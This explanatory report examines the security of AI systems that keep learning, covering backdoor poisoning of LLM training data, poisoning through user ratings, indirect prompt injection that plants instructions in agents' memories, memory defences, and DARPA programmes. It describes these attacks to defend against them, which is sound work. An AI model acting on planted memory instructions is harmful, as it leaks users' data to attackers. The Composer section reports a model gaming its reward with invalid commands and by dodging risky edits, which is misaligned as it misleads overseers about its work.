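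The inspection would also have to be repeated as the system learns. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, criticises assessing AI systems as if they were frozen and argues for following how a system changes as it learns. For voting filters, the service could record the margins on a fixed set of trusted messages after every update. Margins that shrink from month to month would show that the guarantee was weakening before any verdict changed, although changes in the mail unrelated to an attack could shrink them too.

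## Language models and agents that learn in use

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Suppose the mail service now offers an assistant, built on such a model, that reads a user's mail, answers questions about it and pays invoices. The assistant can change in three ways after its release. The developer can train its weights further, either on new text or on users' ratings of its answers. The assistant can also write notes to a memory that it reads in later sessions, which leaves its weights unchanged.

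Ratings affect a model's weights only after a delay. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write that providers collect ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators and periodically update their models with them. This is closer to periodic retraining than to online learning. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists ratings and documents fetched from outside among the live data that an attacker can poison. Memory, by contrast, can change after every session. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents, which are language models that use software tools to act, increasingly rely on long-term memory to carry information from one task to the next.

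DARPA's definition of continual learning is broad enough to include an assistant that takes notes. However, DARPA mentions "model corruption" and avoiding a full retrain in the challenge, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of learning that changes a model's weights.

### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 420,000 poisoned tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) were enough to attack a model pretrained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for that model. Souly and Rando's team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

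Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

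Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution. Clean documents also hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model has learned about it. The number of poisoned examples in a backdoor attack matters much more than their share, whereas the attacker's share set the limit for the moving-mean detector because honest readings corrected it. Limiting each source to 1% of the training text would give a large model almost no protection against a backdoor, since the attacker needs far less than that.

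These experiments tested pretraining, not continual learning. The team's closest test to continual learning used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger worked almost every time at first, then slowly lost its effect. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

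The Pythia results also showed that packing more poisoned examples into each batch raised the total number needed for the attack to work. The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, an attacker who poisons slowly, adding a few examples to every update, needs fewer examples than one who delivers them all at once, and is also harder to notice. The effect appeared only when batches contained a lot of poison, so a realistic attacker might see little difference.

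### Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

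Researchers have not settled whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test this under realistic conditions, and they call the earlier findings inconclusive. Yiming Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived two common kinds of fine-tuning, but their larger models had not trained on the usual amount of text for their size. Hubinger and colleagues, also in 2024, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not plant them during pretraining. Neither result establishes what would happen to a model that its developer updates every month for years. Clean text in each update might weaken the backdoor a little, as it did in Pythia, but each update would also give the attacker a chance to renew the backdoor with a few more documents.

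A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator appears to have planted malicious text in the training data of R1, a commercial model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that Pliny put the text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. The paper's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and a single episode cannot show how often such attempts fail. It does suggest that an outsider can tamper with a model without access to its developer's systems.

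The acknowledgements of Souly and colleagues name British public funders and do not mention DARPA.

### Poisoning through ratings

Hillel and colleagues showed that a user can push a language model toward a false statement just by rating its answers, even though learning from ratings looks fairly safe because the model writes the answers and the user can only approve or reject them. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between an accurate statement and a false one, and approves the answer whenever the false one comes up. The attack needs the model to produce the false statement only some of the time, because the attacker can't approve a statement that never appears, and further approval would hardly change a model that always produces it.

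They tested the attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were the attacker's. After training with ratings that promoted an imaginary animal, the model chose the false description over the true one in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before training. With false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. When 100 malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

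The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it would for a real user. With up to 2,000 malicious ratings, the model went back to its earlier knowledge about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings, half of the total, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped a security check after only 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new falsehood.

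They also repeated the multiple-choice test with a second training method and describe the effects as comparable. But the shift toward the false answer was 11%, far below the increase with the first method, so the choice of method may matter more than they suggest. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attacks, so an operator who watched only such scores would have missed the attacks.

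Hillel and colleagues tested no defences. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives the example of a travel agent that learns from ratings which airlines its users prefer, and lists signs of manipulation that the operator could watch for. These include a sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings from one region, and ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals. Such signs would expose a crude attack, but not one that spread 200 ratings over a year, at irregular times and from different places. Bursztein's limit on each user's contribution would at least make that attack harder, since an attacker limited to five ratings per account would need 40 accounts.

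The operator could also ask another language model to check whether each rating is deserved, but this might discard the most valuable ratings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revised answers that a model wrote with and without users' feedback. The feedback led to significantly more successful corrections, yet language-model judges often preferred the uncorrected answers. A judge that cannot recognise an honest correction would be a poor guide to which ratings are malicious. Harmful ratings can also come from users who are not trying to poison the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

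### How poison enters a memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks needs somewhere to keep what it has learned. Most memory systems repeat two steps. Before a session, the system searches the memory for entries related to the user's request and places them in front of the model. After the session, it updates the memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, session t)

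This has the same form as the update rule for weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the system learns by changing M, a store of text. The update U may copy the session, summarise it, extract facts from it or link it to older entries.

An attacker can plant an instruction in a mail assistant's memory without having access to that memory. They can send the assistant's user an email stating that the user wants copies of all invoices forwarded to a certain address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through a document it reads rather than from its user. An assistant without a memory might leak one invoice, but one with a memory may record the instruction as the user's preference and leak every invoice from then on, even after the user has deleted the email.

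For memory poisoning to work, the memory system must store the poisoned text, retrieve it at the right moment, and present it in a way that the model acts on. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* notes that these stages can conflict, because wording that makes the text easier to retrieve may make the system less likely to store it.

### Measuring the damage

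In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured each stage in five open-source memory systems. Their agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to carry out series of 3 to 35 tasks, such as handling bank payments or planning travel. The researchers attacked only by adding one poisoned passage to something the agent read during the first task. In a second round, another language model repeatedly rewrote the passage to suit each memory system. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later sessions.

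| Memory system | What it stores | Runs affected, plain → optimised | Later tasks affected, plain → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% → 71% | 21% → 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of sessions | 39% → 67% | 20% → 30% |
| Graphiti | Entities and the relations between them | 25% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | Several layers, including a core that is always in view | 17% → 51% | 15% → 46% |
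| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% → 40% | 8% → 21% |

The two systems lost the poison at different stages. Mem0 stored the plain poison in only 61% of runs, perhaps because it reduces each session to a few facts and sometimes dropped the instruction. Graphiti stored it in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poison word for word, but the short facts it returned left out the instruction. This resistance is a side effect of discarding detail, which may also remove information useful to the user.

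A test that covered only the first session would have missed much of the harm. Agents using Graphiti obeyed optimised poison immediately in 4% of runs and in a later session in 30%. For Mem0, the figures were 10% and 40%.

Honest data protected the memories better than they had protected the weights in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, and tested agents on tasks from several fields. The poison then affected at most about 5% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. This is because the system retrieves only the entries that best match a request, so the more honest entries there are, the less often the poisoned one appears. But a low rate per task can add up over a long series. With Memora, 45% of runs included at least one successful attack.

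### Deleting a note, and its descendants

An agent's memory is much easier to repair than a neural network's weights. An operator can read the memory, search it and delete a single entry, and the deletion takes effect at once without affecting the rest. Repairing the weights requires saved copies or an unlearning method, and unlearning methods are unreliable.

The attacker also benefits from speed. A poisoned note can influence the next session, whereas a malicious rating does nothing until the provider next trains the model, which leaves time to find it. The operator could hold new notes back for a day, as Kloft and Laskov suggested for new readings, but then the assistant would not remember in the afternoon what its user had told it that morning. Deleting a poisoned note also does not undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending an invoice.

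Deleting the original note may also not be enough, because when an agent reads a poisoned note and acts on it, the record of that session can become a new poisoned note, or descendant. Yang and colleagues found descendants in all five systems. Of the later sessions in which a system retrieved any poison, 18% to 40% involved at least one descendant. With optimised poison, the range was 37% to 63%. Descendants are often paraphrases or fragments, so a search for the original wording will miss some of them. Several notes that agree can also make a malicious instruction look like an established practice.

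This problem also affects weights, where a poisoned batch alters every later update. With text, the operator at least has a chance of tracing the effects. If the system records which notes the agent had read before it wrote each new one, the operator can use those records to find and delete every note that descends from the poisoned one. Without such records, the safest course is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. Copies of text take little storage, but the user loses every legitimate note made since the copy.

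Poison can also pass from one agent to another, for example when several agents share a memory. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, found that entries written by other agents or returned by tools corrupted responses more often than entries from users. If the mail assistant passes a false note about a supplier to an agent that handles the company's accounts, the second agent may be unable to tell that the note came from a stranger's email.

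### Defences for memory

In *MemPoison*, poisoned memories pushed between 55% and 67% of responses toward the attacker's goal when the agents had no defence. A filter that cleans the memory reduced this to 27%, and the agents still completed 93% of their tasks correctly when nobody attacked. With the filter, 8% of responses were corrupt at the easiest of three levels of attack and 37% at the hardest. Yang and colleagues, summarising this benchmark, explain that filters let in entries that look harmless alone and cause damage only when the agent retrieves them together, or when something later triggers them. Slow poisoning poses the same difficulty, which here affects agents that learn by storing memories.

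Most defences for agents look for hidden instructions, teach the model which instructions take priority, or restrict what untrusted text can make it do. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a plain false statement contains no instruction. "The supplier changed its bank account in March" looks like ordinary business email, and a filter that examines only the wording cannot determine whether it is true.

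The alternative is to consider where a note came from. The simplest method adds a bonus for trusted sources to the score that decides which notes to retrieve. *Utility Under Attack* reports that no setting of this bonus was usable for the data it measured. An example suggests why. Suppose a stranger's false note scores 0.9 for relevance and the user's own correct note scores 0.6. The bonus must exceed 0.3 to put the correct note first. With that bonus, an irrelevant note from the user that scores 0.5 also outranks a useful outside email that scores 0.75.

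*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes capping trust instead of adding a bonus. Each note gets one trust score for its source and one for its content, and only the lower score counts, so a confident, well-written note from a stranger gets no more trust than the stranger does. The system also marks everything it derives from an untrusted source, so that the material does not gain trust when a trusted agent summarizes it. The paper found that trust based on content alone is easy to manipulate, because a confident tone earns a high score, while trust capped by source resisted poisoning. The drawback is that the cap limits trust in honest outsiders too, so when a supplier really does change its bank account, the assistant will have to ask the user before accepting the email as true.

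*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes another design, which lowers the trust scores of entries as they age and removes old entries with low scores. This limits how long an undetected poisoned entry can do harm, much as retiring old filters did in temporal voting. It also causes the agent to lose rarely used facts from doubtful but honest sources.

*Utility Under Attack* warns against judging any of these methods by the attack's success rate alone, because a memory that returns nothing useful would score perfectly. The paper therefore measures how much of its usefulness a memory keeps and how often a detector rejects legitimate entries.

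An attacker may want a defence to overreact. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a defence that writes new security rules for itself based on the attacks it sees. The attacker carries out a genuine attack, without touching the stored rules, and the defence responds by writing a rule that still blocks that attack but also blocks legitimate work. The harm lasts because the rule stays in memory. The new rule would pass a test that only repeated the original attack.

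### Standards and public research

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI systems. The self-written rules show that an operator who follows this advice must also protect the updates and check that each new rule still lets honest users do their work.

The vocabulary for these attacks is still changing. According to an OECD summary, NIST's 2025 taxonomy divides attacks on generative AI into supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on agents, and gives mitigations and their limits for each category. On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until December 18. NIST (2026) describes its focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for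 super intelligence, and has added a separate index of them. *Trojan Horse* (2026) sorts the poisoning of agents by whether the attacker alters the agent's memory, its tools, or the documents and web pages around it. The categories overlap. The invoice email, for example, is an indirect prompt injection that ends up poisoning the agent's memory. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, gives memory poisoning its own entry, ASI06.

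Banerjee and Aarne recommend that DARPA or similar agencies start new programmes on detecting secretly altered models, securing the computers that train them, and controlling AI systems whose integrity is uncertain. DARPA's *AI Forge* report already calls for related work. Its challenge on compromised training data covers poisoning at any stage from pretraining to final tuning. Another challenge calls for ways to trace how an agent updates its memory, and a third for groups of agents that can detect and isolate a member under an attacker's control. The continual-learning challenge does not mention agents' memory, so a university team could respond to it by studying weights alone, even though memory is the route by which an attacker can act soonest.

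## Whether a system under attack should keep learning

DARPA wants researchers to secure continual learning because it holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. In some missions, conditions change faster than engineers can retrain a model and check it.
2. A frozen model then fails.
3. Engineers can hold the risks of learning from untrusted data to an acceptable level.

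Older DARPA programmes offer some evidence that conditions can change too fast for a frozen model. The idea that the risks are manageable is closer to a hope, because DARPA adds in the same sentence that researchers still have to solve the "profound security vulnerabilities" that continual learning creates.

### Jammers that learn from the enemy

The best support for the first two premises comes from electronic warfare. A conventional airborne jammer identifies an enemy radar and uses a countermeasure that engineers have already prepared for that radar. DARPA says this works less well as programmable digital radars with unknown behaviour replace fixed analogue ones, and that future radars may sense the jamming and adapt to it.

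DARPA started two programmes to build jammers that learn during a mission. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) targeted wireless communications. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) lists battlefield radios, command networks and the mobile phones used to set off roadside bombs. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) targeted radars. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) describes a closed loop in which the system analyses an unfamiliar signal, creates a countermeasure and judges how well it worked. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told a House subcommittee that the sensing, learning and adapting went on "continually", The National Interest reported.

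Contractors reported success in both programmes. In flight tests of BLADE, Lockheed Martin's system countered new threats in "minutes, not months", according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). BAE Systems countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment for ARC and planned to move on to the most advanced American radars, according to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. These are companies' accounts of their own work, but they make it plausible that a jammer can meet a signal nobody has prepared for, and that months of laboratory work would come too late.

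The enemy could corrupt this kind of learning, because the jammer judges each countermeasure by how the enemy's equipment reacts. Suppose technique A blinds a radar and technique B does nothing. The radar's operators could break off tracking whenever they detect B and carry on as if unaffected when they detect A. The jammer would then learn to prefer B. DARPA's summaries of ARC and BLADE describe enemies who adapt to escape jamming, but not enemies who try to corrupt the jammer's learning.

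Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, made a different case for accepting the risk. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, he argued that a jammer's bad decisions do little harm because it does not control a lethal system and can correct them "almost immediately", while the risks of the alternative are very high. This argument is good for ordinary mistakes but weaker for deception, because a jammer that has learned from false reactions gets no signal that anything needs correcting. The harm then depends on how long the false learning is kept. If the jammer discards what it learned after each flight, the enemy has to repeat the deception every time, but if the air force copies what it learned to every aircraft, one successful deception could weaken a whole fleet.

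### Network defence and flight tests

In October 2022, DARPA (2022) announced Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE), which trains software agents to defend computer networks against intruders who stay hidden for long periods. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earn rewards. DARPA's *CASTLE* explains that detectors get worse as networks legitimately change, and that responding to an intrusion can take months. This supports a weaker version of the second premise, because a frozen detector that gets worse may still be useful and DARPA does not quantify the decline.

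CASTLE's agents practise in imitation networks, so most of their training data come from the defenders' side. According to HigherGov's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE)* (2022), a red team looks for ways into the network using tools that real intruders use, a blue team defends it, and a purple team runs the environments. The plan includes a yearly test in which an imitated intruder attacks the network rather than the agents' training. HSToday reported that DARPA also intended to run agents in instrumented sections of live networks, where an attacker might find it easier to reach the learning process. The University of Virginia's *RAMPART* project has $2.15 million in CASTLE funding until August 2027.

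Practice of this kind is an alternative to learning in use. Engineers can train an agent on many variations of a network, test it, and release it with learning turned off. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, such agents must work in real networks that do not exactly match their training. A well-prepared agent might therefore go longer without an update. But engineers can only simulate changes they have thought of. Tilghman made the same objection to jammers that follow a fixed playbook.

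DARPA's most explicit request for fast learning is for flight testing, where there is no enemy. *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) asks companies for "real-time learning models" of aircraft under test. Each model predicts how the aircraft will behave and how uncertain the prediction is, then improves as flight data arrive. A second AI system chooses the manoeuvres that will improve the model most within a set level of risk. DARPA wants to cut the number of test points by a factor of ten, because major defence programmes take 12 years on average to deliver and flight tests can account for a quarter of an aircraft's development cost. The model must incorporate new data within 24 hours in the programme's first development phase and within ten minutes in the next, with one minute as the goal.

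The technical requirements do not include an attacker. The data come from instruments on an experimental aircraft, and evaluators check the model's predictions against flight data that the developers have not seen. Fast learning is much easier to justify in these conditions than in a jammer, which learns from feedback that its enemy supplies.

| Programme | What the system learns about | Where its data come from | How an enemy could reach the learning |
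|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Enemy radios | The enemy's transmissions | By faking reactions to jamming |
| ARC | Enemy radars | The enemy's transmissions | By faking reactions to jamming |
| CASTLE | Defending networks | Mainly imitation networks | Mostly through any live network used for training |
| CyPhER Forge | An aircraft's behaviour | Detailed simulations and test flights | By tampering with the aircraft, the simulations or the data links |

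### How quickly engineers can check an update

A commercial example suggests that a checked update need not take a long time, as the first premise assumes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version first has to pass a set of tests. In a trial on users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

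Five hours would be quick enough for a mail filter and for many military systems, but not for a jammer that encounters an unfamiliar radar for only a few minutes. The premise therefore holds for fewer systems than DARPA's comparison with periodic retraining suggests. A company that already retrains every five hours is close to continual learning by DARPA's definition. In practice, most operators mainly have to decide how much checking to do before each update.

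Composer's tests were meant to catch accidental damage, and they missed some. The company originally discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties on difficult tasks by issuing invalid commands. Later it learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss attackers, but both faults came from honest users' data, and someone who understood the reward might be able to encourage similar faults.

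### From Tay to poisoned buttons

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual evidence against learning from the public. Within a day of its release in 2016, Tay was posting praise of Hitler. Microsoft said in its apology, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that it had built in filters and run user studies and stress tests before the release.

Learning was only part of the cause of Tay's insults. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations and would also repeat anything a user told it to repeat. A chatbot that did not learn from users but had the same repeat command would have posted the same insults on request. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about poisoning than its fame suggests, but better evidence about testing, since a large company with a serious test plan overlooked something that hostile users found in hours.

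More recently, companies have tried to plant favourable entries in the memories of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, over 60 days. Most were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A user who clicked one asked for a summary and unknowingly also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

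Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and it reports that several behaviours described earlier no longer work on its own assistant. The case still matters for the third premise because it shows that attackers need not be rare or especially hostile, since ordinary marketing was enough to motivate these attempts.

Attack frequency also makes a large difference in theory. For learners that use a weight penalty, Hu and Duan prove that the model still approaches the right answer if the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, however badly. The model also approaches the right answer under frequent attacks if each one adds a limited amount of noise with no consistent direction. Neither guarantee covers frequent attacks that keep pushing the model in the same direction. An attacker with a lasting goal, such as hiding one type of aircraft, has strong reason to attack this way.

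Recent tests also raise doubts about detection. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning attacks on learners that classify traffic from internet-connected devices. Few of the drift alarms coincided with the poisoning, and adversarial training did not consistently protect the learners from flipped labels. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that when a malware classifier has a separate drift detector, an attacker has to defeat both. This should be harder because the two behave differently, but the detector is also a trained model that attackers can poison.

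### How long to wait before learning

A system under attack can freeze its model, learn from new data immediately, or do something in between. In Hu and Duan's analysis, freezing a model is the same as imposing an infinitely strong penalty for changing it, and the system can apply that penalty to one suspicious task and lift it for the next. An operator can also make each update slower or smaller, or require stricter approval for it.

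The simplest precaution is to hold new data for some days, so that staff and software have time to find poison. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose each day of delay costs the mail service $100 a day, because a more current filter would have caught more spam. One day's reports in a hundred contain poison, and poison that reaches the filter does $100,000 of damage. Learning at once therefore costs $1,000 a day on average. For each day the reports wait, the service has a 30% chance of finding any poison that remains. With a delay of d days, the expected cost per day is

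100d + 1,000 × 0.7ᵈ

This is $1,000 with no delay, $690 with a two-day delay, $640 with four days and $782 with seven. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than $100 of poison damage. The table shows this case and four others that each change one assumption.

| Cost of each day's delay | Chance per day of finding poison | Best delay | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
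| $20 | 30% | 8 days | $218 |
| $100 | 30% | 4 days | $640 |
| $400 | 30% | None | $1,000 |
| $100 | 90% | 1 day | $200 |
| $100 | 5% | None | $1,000 |

Jamming resembles the $400 case, since a lesson learned after the encounter is of little use. The last row is closer to slow poisoning. When the service can rarely recognise poison, holding the data only leaves the filter more out of date. A longer delay helps most when detection is neither very good nor very bad.

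The same sums show when the service should stop learning altogether. A frozen filter takes in no new poison, but its losses grow as spam changes. If those losses eventually level off at $600 a day, freezing is slightly cheaper than the best four-day delay. If they level off at $5,000, the service should keep learning even if it detects almost none of the poison. DARPA's claim that the benefits outweigh the risks may therefore be true of some systems but not others. To judge whether it holds for a particular system, an operator needs to estimate how badly the frozen model would do.

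The calculation leaves out the attacker's response. A spammer who knows about a four-day delay can change tactics every three days, which makes waiting more harmful. A patient spammer can also make the poisoned training data harder to find.

### Tests, limits and people

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats continual learning as a choice that an operator has to justify. Its *Machine learning principles* say that continual learning can improve security, because a changing model is harder to attack, but advise operators to treat every retrained model as new and test it as they tested the original. The principles also suggest running the new version alongside the old one, or trying it on a small group of users first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* notes that operators may have to repeat the security assessment several times a day if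 the model changes often.

A trusted test set makes part of this work automatic, but a poorly designed test lets slow poisoning through. Suppose the mail service rejects any new filter that scores more than 0.1 percentage points below the previous night's. On 1,000 test messages, that allows one more mistake each night. After 100 nights, the filter could be wrong about 100 more messages without failing the test. The service could stop this by also comparing each new filter with a fixed earlier one, and the NCSC advises watching for divergence from both. The test messages also have to stay current, because a filter could do well on last year's mail and badly on this year's. Even with these changes, a filter with a backdoor would probably pass the test.

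Another option is to freeze most of the system and let a small part adapt. Tilghman accepted full autonomy for jammers only within a "constrained profile". Engineers might, for example, fix the frequencies and power that a jammer may use and let it learn only which approved technique to try. An enemy who deceived the jammer could then make it choose a poor technique, but could not make it jam a friendly radio. An assistant with frozen weights and an editable memory works the same way. Microsoft's users can look through their saved memories and delete a planted entry. However, the adaptive part may be too small to learn what the mission requires, as when none of a jammer's approved techniques works.

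Human approval works best when people can understand what they are approving. In CyPhER Forge, experts approve the test and safety plans before a flight, and people then monitor the changes the system makes in the air. DARPA wants them to intervene in fewer than one manoeuvre in ten, and ideally one in a hundred. Experts can read a flight plan but not a change to millions of weights, so a person approving a model update has to rely on its test results and adds little to them. The NCSC recommends calling in a person when some measure of the model diverges by more than a set amount. This reserves human review for unusual updates but misses an attacker who stays below the threshold. User approval offers even less protection if users do not see what they are agreeing to, as with the people who clicked a button for a summary.

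Operators can combine these precautions by letting a system learn at two speeds. During a flight, a jammer could adapt within minutes by changing only its small adaptive part, then return to its tested state after landing. Engineers would then study the recordings, compare them with those from other aircraft and intelligence sources, and decide what to add to the permanent model. An enemy could still mislead one aircraft for one flight. To corrupt the permanent model, it would have to deceive consistently across many flights, acting jammed each time the useless technique appeared.
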